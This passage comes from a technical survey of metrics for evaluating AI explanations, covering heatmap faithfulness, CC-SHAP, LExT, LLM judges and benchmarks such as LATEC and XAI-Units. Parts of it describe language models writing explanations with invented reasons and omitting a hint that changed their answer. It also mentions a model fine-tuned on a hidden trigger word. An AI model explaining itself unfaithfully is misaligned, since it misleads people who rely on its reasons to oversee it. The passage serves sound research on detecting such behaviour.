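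PASTA-score uses no information about how the classifier behaves when the image changes. Suppose one classifier recognises a butterfly by its wings and another by the leaf beneath it. A heatmap that highlights the wings gets the same PASTA-score for both classifiers, although it is wrong about the second. Kazmierczak and colleagues intend the score to complement faithfulness metrics, but in one application they use it alone to choose the best of several explanations for each image. This would favour a convincing heatmap over a faithful one whenever the classifier relies on something people don't expect.

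#### Overlap with human rationales and faithfulness

Overlap with human marks would still be useful to an auditor if it correlated with faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty tested this on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which people have marked the words that determine how the sentences relate. They measured faithfulness with their win rates against random rationales of equal length. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, with about 400 examples each, the correlation between overlap (IoU) and win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value (p > 0.5).

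With this sample size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more. It could easily have missed a weaker one, but even a correlation of 0.14 would explain only about 2% of the variation in win rates. For these models and this task, overlap with human rationales is therefore nearly useless for predicting an individual explanation's measured win rate.

The result is weaker evidence about faithfulness. Win rates are noisy on short texts, as the previous section showed, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in the measured win rates were real, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1. GPT-2 also performed no better than guessing on e-SNLI, so there was little successful reasoning for its explanations to match. And because the comparison was between examples within each model, it doesn't show whether explanation methods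 with a higher average overlap are also more faithful on average. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the two qualities probably need separate assessment, which is sensible even if they are weakly related.

### Coherence as a stand-in for correctness

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) makes a more general argument for relying on coherence. When people explain things to one another, they can rarely prove that an explanation is correct, so they accept it if it fits what they observe afterwards. Jacovi and colleagues apply the same standard to AI. A person who reads an explanation forms a mental model of how the system behaves, and the explanation succeeds if further observations don't contradict that model. After a long enough search without contradictions, the explanation counts as "correct enough". Jacovi and colleagues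 think society or regulators should decide how long the search must be.

On this account, faithfulness is useful but neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Suppose a sentiment model rates "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a faithful explanation highlights "Mexican". A reader might conclude that the model responds to the country, when it actually responds to the type of food, and would then make wrong predictions about other reviews.

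Jacovi and colleagues add that many tests of faithfulness actually test coherence, though they say this "with some reservation". If similar inputs get different explanations, a reader who expected the explanation to generalise has found a contradiction. When a simple model stands in for a complex one, every input on which their outputs differ is a contradiction. Simulatability tests, in which people predict the model's output, also check for contradictions.

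The argument is convincing for tests that check an explanation against the model's behaviour, but not for tests that only compare explanations with each other. A simple stand-in model fails when its output differs from the original model's, and an explanation fails a removal test when the model's score doesn't fall as the explanation implied. The central blob is the same for every input, so it passes any test of similarity between neighbouring inputs, and it passes coherency for the same reason.

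A heatmap method that produces a central blob for every image fails the definition of coherence that Jacovi and colleagues propose. Someone who saw these heatmaps would expect the model to ignore the edges, so they would find a contradiction if they covered a dog at the left edge of a photograph and the prediction changed. How soon they find one depends on the photographs. If one in ten has its subject at the edge, and covering the subject always changes the prediction, checking five photographs at random finds a contradiction 41% of the time and checking twenty finds one 88% of the time. If every subject is in the centre, they might never find one, so the evaluator needs to include images on which a wrong explanation would fail.

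## Scoring written explanations from language models

To score the faithfulness of a written explanation, an evaluator needs some way to link it to the model's answer. The explanation has no numbers to correlate with a gradient, and often no list of input words to delete. Language models write fluently regardless of how they reached their answers, so their explanations tend to score well on coherence even when the stated reasons are invented.

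Testing the explanation for sufficiency, as if it were a rationale, doesn't work well. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained T5, a 220-million-parameter language model, to answer everyday questions using explanations that people had written. With three possible answers per question, accuracy was 85% from the explanation alone and 90% when the model also saw the question. With five possible answers, the figures were 69% and 81%. One explanation, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time," is reasonable but only makes sense next to the question, which asks what people eating hamburgers with friends are trying to do.

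An explanation can pass a sufficiency test by revealing the answer. *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating written explanations, uses integrated gradients to find such leaks.

Wiegreffe and her co-authors focused mainly on models that produce an answer and an explanation together. They pointed out that a large model trained on both tasks could learn to do both well without using the same information for each. They therefore proposed two tests of whether the answer and the explanation are associated. One adds noise to the input and checks whether the answer and the explanation are similarly robust to it. The other, feature importance agreement, checks whether they depend on the same input words.

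### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

Suppose a model reads the review "Mexican food, dull service", rates it as negative, and gives the explanation "Dull service". To measure feature importance agreement, the evaluator takes the gradient of the answer's score with respect to each input word and reduces each gradient to a single number. The evaluator then does the same for the explanation's score, which can be the sum of its words' log-probabilities, and compares the two sets of numbers.

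Suppose the answer depends most on "Mexican" and then "dull", while the explanation depends most on "dull" and then "service". The top-two lists share one word, so the agreement is 0.5, which is also the average for random rankings of four words. Comparing only the top words gives an agreement of 0.

Wiegreffe and her co-authors report that T5 showed good agreement on their datasets. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, find this surprising and suggest that it may be due to loose thresholds, including the number of words that count as important, and to design choices that Wiegreffe's team didn't justify or vary.

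#### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's own score, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP instead of gradients and needs no cut-off. It has four steps:

1. For each word the model outputs, compute the SHAP value φⱼ of every input word j.
2. Divide by the total size of the values, so that outputs with different probabilities are comparable: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.
3. Average these ratios over all the words in the answer, and separately over all the words in the explanation.
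4. Take the cosine similarity of the two averages.

For the four-word review, the calculation might look like this:

| Input word | SHAP value for "negative" | Ratio for the answer | Ratio for "Dull" | Ratio for "service" | Average for the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mexican | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| food | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dull | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
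| service | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The cosine similarity is 0.13 / (0.65 × 0.65) = 0.31. The score is low, as it should be, because the explanation leaves out the word that mattered most. If the answer had depended mostly on "dull", with ratios of 0.1, −0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the similarity would have been 0.88.

But CC-SHAP doesn't account for what the explanation claims. If the model had written "The word 'Mexican' played no part", that sentence would probably depend heavily on "Mexican" in the input, as the answer does, so a false explanation could score high. A true explanation could also score lower. "I went by 'Mexican' and ignored the dull service" would be true, but writing it requires all the main words in the review. This is a reason to doubt Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that similar input contributions are a necessary condition for faithfulness.

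In repeated experiments, the models wrote different explanations each time, but CC-SHAP barely changed because the input contributions stayed almost the same. The paper presents this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the score is insensitive to differences between explanations that matter to a reader.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and all the earlier tests for written explanations measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes and still be consistent. They conclude that judging whether an explanation is faithful requires examining the model's internals, and that even then it is unclear how similar the two processes would have to be.

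They support this by comparing CC-SHAP with earlier tests on 11 models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. One earlier test, counterfactual edits, inserts words that change the model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions them. Another, biasing features, adds a hint such as "Suggested answer is (A)" and marks an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on e-SNLI, the sentence pairs used in earlier sections, counterfactual edits rated 65% of explanations as faithful and biasing features rated 1% as faithful.

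The disagreement is slightly less damaging than it looks, partly because counterfactual edits tested explanations written after the answer, while biasing features tested reasoning written before it. Many of the models were also bad at the tasks. That version of Llama 2 got 23% of the e-SNLI examples right when it answered first, where guessing would get 33%. GPT-2 had the highest CC-SHAP value in the main results, 0.35, on a task with two options, where it was right 49% of the time.

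The objection that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness is correct if faithfulness means matching the model's internal process. If it means matching the model's behaviour, "self-consistency" describes some of the tests better than others. It fits CC-SHAP, which only checks whether the answer and the explanation depend on similar inputs. It fits the biasing features test less well, because the evaluator adds a known influence on the answer and looks for it in the explanation, which checks the explanation against something outside the text.

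Scores based on input importance also have the faults of the attribution method they use. Gradients have the problems described earlier. For SHAP, *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear which baseline to use when removing words. CC-SHAP also has to estimate the SHAP values by sampling. For an input of 20 word pieces, it tries 41 of about a million possible combinations, and it takes around four minutes per example. *RORA* points out that gradients take much less computation.

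### Coherence of prose

Software can check the internal coherence of an explanation one sentence at a time. ROSCOE, a suite of scores for step-by-step reasoning from 2023, includes checks of this kind. A natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, reads every pair of sentences. If pᵢⱼ is the estimated probability that sentences i and j contradict each other, one possible score is

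consistency = 1 − max pᵢⱼ

The letter in the first section, which says the applicant's debt was to blame and also that it was unimportant, might have a pᵢⱼ of 0.95, which gives a consistency of 0.05. A repetition score is calculated in the same way, but from the similarity between sentences. A support score measures whether each sentence follows from the input or from earlier sentences.

Taking the maximum over sentence pairs penalises long explanations, because three sentences make three pairs and ten make 45. If the inference model wrongly labels 2% of pairs as contradictions, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 6% for three sentences to 60% for ten.

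None of these checks can detect a well-constructed false explanation. For example, the bank in the first section, which scores applicants by postcode alone, could send this letter: "Your debt is high. High debt makes repayment less likely. We have therefore declined your application." The letter has no contradictions or repetition, and each sentence supports the next.

#### Ratings by people and by judge models

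Ratings can cover more than contradiction and repetition. For *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) asked 48 native English speakers to rate explanations for coherence and trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The study examined quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The explanations were for e-SNLI examples and came from three Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, each at full precision and in three quantised versions.

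The average coherence rating fell from 3.38 at full precision to 3.07 after quantisation, but people rated one quantised version of the largest model higher than the original (3.71 compared with 3.50).

Wang and his co-authors also had three language models rate the same explanations, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judges were much more generous than people:

| Rater | Average coherence, full precision | Average coherence, quantised |
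| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3.38 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.82 | 4.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.78 | 4.55 |
| Gemma3-27B | 4.80 | 4.74 |

DeepSeek-R1's average didn't change at all. With most ratings close to 5, the judges had little room to register differences that people noticed.

None of the judges' ratings correlated significantly with people's. GPT-OSS-120B came closest on coherence, with a correlation of 0.50 (p = 0.10). But that correlation is based on only 12 averages, one for each version of a model, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. Without the one version that both people and the judge rated lowest, it falls to 0.17. The study therefore doesn't show that judges and people disagree about coherence in general, but it gives no grounds for replacing people with these judges.

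The judges agreed with each other far better, with a correlation of 0.82 between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on coherence. An evaluator who checked one judge only against another would have trusted both too much. Wang and his co-authors suggest that the judges may converge on surface features such as fluency and length.

The instructions defined a coherent explanation as one that is sensible and clear and "effectively captures the rationale". Participants had no way to know the model's actual reasons, so if "rationale" means those reasons, their ratings measure whether the explanation seemed to capture good reasons.

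### LExT and what its faithfulness score tests

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combine plausibility P and faithfulness F into one score for written explanations. They start from the average of the two and subtract a penalty for the difference between them, which simplifies to the harmonic mean:

LExT = 2PF / (P + F)

The LExT evaluation covered six models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of medical questions. On QPain, which covers decisions about treating pain, Gemma had the highest plausibility, at 0.79, but a faithfulness of only 0.23. Its LExT score was 0.36, whereas a simple average of the two would have been 0.51.

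Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness is based mainly on how similar the explanation is to an expert's. Consistency is 1 minus the variance of that similarity when the evaluator repeats or rewords the prompt. This formula penalizes inconsistency very little. In one published example, the similarity fell from 0.87 on the first attempt to 0.32 on the fifth, by which point the model was writing nonsense. A model whose similarity alternated between those two values would still have a consistency of 0.93. Every consistency score in the results is at least 0.96, so all six models get almost half a point of plausibility from consistency alone, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

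The faithfulness score has three parts:

| Part | What the evaluator does | What earns a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | A larger model writes questions based on the explanation | The tested model judges that the explanation answers them |
| Counterfactual stability | A larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer | The tested model changes its answer after reading it |
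| Contextual faithfulness | The tested model names five key words, and the evaluator removes them from the input | The tested model reports that it lacks the information to answer |

The first part hardly tests faithfulness. A question generated from the bank's false letter might be "Why did the bank decline the application?", and the letter gives the answer, high debt. The letter would pass even though the bank's model used only the postcode. This part measures whether the explanation clearly answers questions generated from it, which is closer to internal coherence.

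Counterfactual stability tests whether a model follows an explanation placed in its prompt, not whether the original explanation describes how the model reached its answer. For example, a model that decides by postcode might still change its answer when told that the applicant's debt is low. A model also scores lower if it keeps a correct answer when the rewritten explanation is wrong.

Contextual faithfulness comes closest to the deletion tests for rationales, because it removes supposedly important words and checks the model's response. But it tests a separate list of key words, not the explanation. Its score also depends on how readily a model answers that it doesn't know. Meditron, a medical model, scored 0.59 on QPain, which Shailya and her co-authors attribute to the model answering "Unknown" by default. Like other deletion tests, contextual faithfulness can miss redundant words when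 it removes them one at a time.

The published faithfulness scores may not include all three parts. Shailya and her co-authors describe the score as an average of its parts, but 11 of the 12 results match the average of only two, counterfactual stability and contextual faithfulness. For Gemma on QPain, those were 0.47 and 0, which average to 0.23. Including its question-answering score of 0.18 would have lowered the average to 0.21. For Llama 3 on the same questions, including the question-answering score would have lowered faithfulness from 0.58 to 0.46.

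#### Using the score to select explanations

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues used LExT's faithfulness score in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026), which tested whether putting worked examples with explanations into prompts improved four models' accuracy on six tasks. Explanations written by another language model or by people often helped more than the tested model's own. On a set of common-sense questions, for example, average accuracy was 80% with explanations from GPT-4o-mini, 77% with human ones and 75% with the models' own.

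They then used either LExT's score or a second metric to select the models' own explanations for faithfulness. The second metric edits an explanation to support another answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer, which is almost the same test as LExT's counterfactual stability. Yet their results conflicted for about half of the explanations.

Some of this conflict may come from the cut-off. LExT's score is continuous, so Dhaini and his co-authors counted the top quarter of explanations as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. If the second metric passed three-quarters of the explanations, the two metrics would disagree on at least half, even if every explanation in LExT's top quarter also passed the second metric. Dhaini and his co-authors are still right to recommend against treating either metric as ground truth.

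Selecting the most faithful explanations raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point with either metric. On the five tasks other than school mathematics, the explanations that scored lowest on the second metric raised accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 for those that scored highest. An unfaithful explanation can still teach a model how to do a task, so these results don't show that either metric is wrong about faithfulness. The explanations were also an odd test of faithfulness, because the model had originally got the examples wrong and the researchers had it write new explanations for the correct answers instead of its own.

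### High coherence with low faithfulness

Wang and his co-authors also used the two scores described earlier to measure how quantisation affected the faithfulness of explanations from six Qwen and Llama models. On average, the share of explanations that passed the biasing features test fell by 3.4 percentage points, and CC-SHAP fell by 0.05. They call these declines moderate and also report falls of up to 4.4% in automatic measures of explanation quality.

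More than half of the average fall on the biasing features test comes from one combination, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model compressed to 4 bits with a method called GPTQ. Without it, the average fall would be 1.6 points. The two scores also differ on which models got worse. One 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost little on the biasing features test for e-SNLI (87.0% to 83.4%), but its CC-SHAP dropped from 0.74 to 0.28.

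The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model shows the opposite pattern. The table gives its results on e-SNLI and on HealthFC, a set of health claims to check against evidence:

| Measure | e-SNLI, full precision | e-SNLI, 4-bit | HealthFC, full precision | HealthFC, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the task | 69.5% | 78.5% | 45.1% | 36.6% |
| TIGERScore (best is 0) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
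| CC-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Biasing features (judged faithful) | 90.0% | 41.8% | 94.3% | 49.4% |

TIGERScore uses a fine-tuned language model to look for errors in a text's coherence, informativeness and accuracy, and subtracts between 0.5 and 5 points for each one. An average of −0.25 means it found no errors in at least half of the explanations. The quantised model's explanations scored as well on e-SNLI as they did before quantisation, and CC-SHAP scores improved on both datasets. But on the biasing features test, more than half of the explanations did not mention a hint that had changed the answer.

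An evaluator would notice this only by comparing the answers and explanations with and without the hint. CC-SHAP can't be expected to find the problem when measured on inputs without a hint.

The next step would be to measure separately how often the hint changed the answer and how often the explanation then mentioned it. Suppose that at full precision the hint changes 10 answers in 100 and no explanation mentions it. The test rates 90% of explanations as faithful. If quantisation increases the number of changed answers to 58, and again no explanation mentions the hint, the rate falls to 42%. The rate would fall only because the hint changed more answers, since the explanations omit it every time in both cases. A developer would then need to make the model's answers less sensitive to hints as well as work on its explanations.

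## Testing the metrics before trusting a ranking

Before relying on a metric's ranking of explanation methods, an evaluator needs to know whether the metric is reliable and valid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) borrows these terms from psychological testing, where reliability is the consistency of a test's results and validity is the extent to which the test measures what its designers intended. A metric that counted the bright pixels in a heatmap would be perfectly reliable, but it wouldn't be a valid measure of faithfulness.

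### Agreement between images, methods and metrics

A psychologist can't look up a patient's true level of anxiety, but can check whether different raters and questionnaires agree about it. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, adapted three such checks to heatmap metrics:

- **Inter-rater reliability.** Each image plays the part of a rater. The check is whether different images put the explanation methods in the same order.
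- **Inter-method reliability.** The check is whether an image that gets a high score with one method also gets high scores with the others.
- **Internal consistency.** The check is whether different metrics agree about the same method.

Tomsett and colleagues left out a fourth standard check, repeating the test, because their methods and models always gave the same output for the same input. Evaluators need this check for LIME, sampled SHAP values and written explanations, which can change from run to run.

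The invented scores below show how an average can hide unreliability. Each score is how much the model's output falls when we remove the pixels that a method ranks highest, so higher scores are better.

| Image | Method A | Method B | Method C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | A, C, B |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | C, B, A |
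| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | A, C, B |

Method A has the best average score, but without image 3 it would have the worst. Each method's average rank is exactly 2, and the average rank correlation between images is −0.33, so the methods have no consistent order across these images. Inter-method reliability is much higher, because all three methods score higher on images 1 and 3 than on images 2 and 4. The score here depends more on the image than on the method, perhaps because the model was more confident about images 1 and 3, so its confidence could drop further.

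Tomsett and colleagues found that saliency metrics can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, and concluded that the rankings they produce can be untrustworthy. DAIS's *Inconsistency in Explanation Metrics*, a summary from the research programme behind the study, reports that scores computed over all the test images also had high variance. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scores depended heavily on such seemingly minor choices as whether the test replaced pixels with zeros or random noise, and whether it removed the most or the least important pixels first.

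Rankings may differ between images because the metric is unreliable or because a method explains some images well and others badly. Either way, the average ranking is a poor guide to whether a particular heatmap is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues point out that existing metrics estimate the faithfulness of a method, but someone acting on a single output needs to know whether the explanation of that output is faithful.

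Better design can make a metric more reliable. Faithfulness correlation, for example, removes random sets of pixels, but 100 sets are only a tiny fraction of those possible in a 224 × 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels. Gevaert and colleagues removed random sets of image segments instead and found that this improved the signal-to-noise ratio on large images.

### Conflicting metrics in the large benchmarks

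Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared metrics on a much larger scale in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that trace the surface of an object). Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. The benchmark uses three datasets and three network designs for each kind of data, which gives 7,560 combinations after leaving out methods that don't work on some networks.

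For each method, they tested whether its ranks under different metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, ranks under the faithfulness metrics did so in 44% of cases on average. The figure was 100% for Expected Gradients (another name for GradientSHAP), 33% for integrated gradients and 0% for occlusion. With only 11 ranks, a non-significant result doesn't show that the rankings were random, but the metrics still disagreed widely. On the ResNet-50 network, which allows 14 of the methods, the standard deviation of a method's faithfulness ranks averaged 3.35, compared with about 4 for random ranks from 1 to 14.

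Klein and colleagues argue against averaging raw scores from different metrics, because the metrics use different scales and some produce extreme values. They take the median score over the images for each dataset and network, average these medians, and then rank the methods separately under each metric. They report the mean and median of a method's ranks together with the standard deviation, which shows how much the metrics disagree. These are some of the results for faithfulness on images:

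| Method | Mean rank | Median rank | Standard deviation | Best rank | Worst rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 4 | 3.1 | 1 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 6 | 3.8 | 1 | 13 |
| LRP attention | 7.5 | 6 | 6.0 | 1 | 17 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 16 | 2.9 | 9 | 17 |

DeepLIFT SHAP approximates SHAP values in neural networks faster. LRP attention combines a transformer's attention weights with a rule for passing relevance backwards through the network. It has the same mean and median rank as integrated gradients, but it comes first under three metrics and last under sufficiency. Its average rank is also based on fewer models, because it works only on transformers.

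The mean rank still counts each metric separately, although some are very similar. Six of the 11 faithfulness metrics remove or restore features in order of importance, so that kind of test dominates the average. On the 3D scans, three other metrics produced identical rankings of all 17 methods. Twelve of those methods appear in the order the benchmark lists them, so the ranks may come from tied scores or a calculation error.

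Klein and colleagues report that Expected Gradients is consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. Their table doesn't support this for point clouds, where its mean faithfulness rank is 8.0 out of 14, no better than the 7.5 that random ranks would average.

#### The random control and the average score in M4

Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, tested explanation methods on both images and film reviews. Their results for ResNet-50 include a random heatmap:

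| Heatmap | Removal, most important first | Gap between the two removal orders | Agreement across models | Infidelity (lower is better) | Synthetic patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

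Grad-CAM barely beats random numbers on the first metric, because removing enough pixels in any order ruins the photograph. The second metric, the gap between the two removal orders, cancels most of this damage, as random rationales of equal length did for text. Grad-CAM scores far better than random numbers on this metric. Without the random row, a reader might mistake 0.628 for a good score.

The agreement-across-models metric compares a method's heatmap for one network with the average of its heatmaps for several networks. It is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because a method that produced the same central blob for every network would get a perfect score of 1.

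No method comes first on all five metrics, so Li and colleagues combine the metrics into one score. They standardise each metric across the methods tested on a network, reverse the sign of infidelity, and add up the results. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM comes first with a total of 1.2, followed by integrated gradients with −0.5 and SmoothGrad with −0.7.

This order depends on a difference of 0.002 in the synthetic test, in which the researchers added patches to images and trained the model to rely on them. All three methods found the patches almost perfectly, scoring 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998. But standardising stretches these scores to the same spread as every other metric, which adds about 1.2 to Grad-CAM's total and takes about 1.2 from SmoothGrad's. Without the synthetic test, SmoothGrad would come first with about 0.5 and Grad-CAM would have about 0.

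#### Whether a ranking carries over to other data

Gevaert and colleagues tested metrics on eight datasets, ranging from 28 × 28 images of digits to 224 × 224 photographs, and found that the results varied significantly between datasets. They advise developers to recompute the metrics for each new use. They also found that DeepSHAP, a method with a strong theoretical basis, doesn't necessarily do better than DeepLIFT, which takes less computation.

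Klein and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in LATEC, where rankings mostly carried over between datasets and network designs within one kind of data. The two findings are compatible, because the datasets in Gevaert's study differ more in image size and the researchers changed the network along with the image size. Klein and colleagues limit their advice to data with similar dimensions and characteristics.

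They also note that the ranks of CAM methods often change between network designs. In M4, for example, Grad-CAM's total was the highest of the three methods on ResNet-50 but the lowest on ResNet-101, which is in the same family of networks. These totals do, however, have the problem described above.

### Models with known mechanisms

Metrics can agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. LATEC's three complexity metrics met the standard for agreement in every case on images, but Klein and colleagues doubt that they measure what people mean by a simple heatmap. All three treat each pixel separately, so methods that pick out a few scattered pixels score better, and Grad-CAM++ scores worse because it highlights one connected region.

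To test a metric's validity, researchers need a model whose mechanism they know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network isolates one kind of behaviour. They compare the networks to software unit tests, which check one function at a time.

One of the tests covers features that cancel each other. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature would usually lower the predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. A simplified network of this kind could be:

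output = max(0, 2x − 10c)

Here c is 1 if the cancelling feature is present and 0 otherwise. When x = 3, the output is 6 if c = 0 and 0 if c = 1. For an input with x = 3 and c = 1, the benchmark computes its ground truth by first switching x from its baseline of zero to 3, which adds 6, and then switching c from 0 to 1, which subtracts 6, so the correct attribution is (6, −6).

Gradient times input gives (0, 0), because 2x − 10c is negative at this input and the output is flat there. Integrated gradients also gives (0, 0), because the same expression is negative along the whole straight path from the baseline. SHAP averages the two orders of switching. Switching x first gives (6, −6), and switching c first gives (0, 0) because neither switch changes the output, so the average is (3, −3).

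In this example, the mean squared error is 36 for the gradient methods and 9 for SHAP. The published errors on the full test show a similar gap for the handcrafted networks, but not for ordinary networks trained on the same data:

| Method | Error, handcrafted network | Error, trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME (lasso) | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
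| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

On the trained networks, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley value sampling are too close to rank, since their errors varied by about 0.02 over five trials. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients are zero.

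Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate SHAP values, but Kernel SHAP's error is more than eight times as large. Most of that error probably comes from its approximation, so more samples might reduce it.

Even when we know a model's mechanism, we still have to decide what an attribution means. In the simplified network, SHAP's (3, −3) is exactly right by SHAP's own definition. It counts as an error only because the benchmark fixes the order of switching. This choice makes the conflict easy to see, but SHAP would have received a perfect score under a different choice.

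#### Networks trained on synthetic data

A network trained on synthetic data may not follow the rule that generated the data, so OpenXAI designed its dataset so that the most accurate possible model must follow it. Lee and colleagues object that this guarantees nothing about the imperfect models that training produces. Their own networks for the cancelling test made prediction errors, so some of the attribution error in the last column may come from the networks departing from the rule.

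It can be hard to tell whether an explanation is bad or the model is behaving unexpectedly. Lee and colleagues call this the blame problem, a term from earlier work. It affects their image test, in which networks classify shapes pasted onto textured backgrounds. With a convolutional network and balanced backgrounds, at least 94% of the attribution fell on the shape. With a vision transformer, about 70% did. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer does use more of the background, but they can't rule out from these scores alone that the explanation methods work less well on transformers.

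Handcrafted networks avoid the blame problem, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a method's results on them may not represent its results on real models. The gradient methods' errors in the table show how much the results can change.

For text, the benchmark fine-tunes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a rare trigger word appears in the prompt. Feature ablation, which removes one piece of the prompt at a time, gave the trigger a score of only 0.078 out of 1. On a second version of the model, trained harder on the trigger at the expense of its other abilities, the score was 1.000. The five methods ranked in the same order on both models, but an evaluator who saw only the first score would have judged feature ablation very differently from one who saw only the second.

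Unit tests are also useful for finding software errors. In one network, some features shift every class's logit equally, so DeepLIFT should give them no importance. The version in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied to probabilities instead of logits, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

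### Parameter randomisation

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that works on ordinary networks with unknown mechanisms. The evaluator replaces the network's trained parameters with random values, reruns the explanation method on the same image, and compares the two heatmaps. If they are similar, the method can't be showing what the network learned.

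Gevaert and colleagues measure the similarity between explanations with the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation, and a method passes if the result is close to zero. A method that always highlights the same central blob would have a correlation of 1 and fail. Sarpong and Commey give guided backpropagation, which changes the rule for passing gradients backwards, as a standard example of a method that fails.

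Passing the test shows only that the heatmap depends on the network's parameters. A method that seeded a random number generator with the parameters would pass, but its heatmaps would have nothing to do with how the network computes its output. The test is therefore a minimum requirement and can't rank the methods that pass.

Later researchers found that methods can fail the test for reasons other than ignoring the parameters. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the result can depend on the task the network was trained for. The data can affect the result too. If 80% of the pixels in an image of a digit are black, with a value of zero, gradient times input is zero at those pixels for every network. Even if the attributions for the trained and randomised networks are unrelated at the other pixels, ranking pixels by absolute value gives a correlation of about 0.98, because both heatmaps put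 the black pixels last, and the method fails. If the ranking keeps the signs, and positive and negative values are equally common, the correlation is about zero and the method passes.

Adebayo and colleagues originally randomised a network one layer at a time. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that when some layers keep their trained values, the channels with high activations are still likely to contribute a lot to the output. A faithful heatmap may therefore change little. Gevaert and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the trained network only with a fully randomised one.

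Hedström and colleagues (2023) raised the opposite concern, that noisy heatmaps can make a method do better on the test. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have a correlation near zero, so a method with noisy heatmaps may pass more easily than one with clean heatmaps. This could favour plain gradients, which are often noisy in deep networks.

None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a trained model should depend on its parameters. Their findings support investigating further when an explanation fails the test, repeating the test on each dataset, and giving little weight to small differences between correlations.

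### Explanations optimised for the metric

If a metric can score any explanation, a computer can search for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah (2023) did this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They used beam search, which builds an explanation one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. To choose a four-word rationale from a 20-word review, checking every possibility would take 4,845 runs of the model, while a beam search that keeps five candidates needs at most 290. Their explanations scored strongly compared with those from established methods such as LIME.

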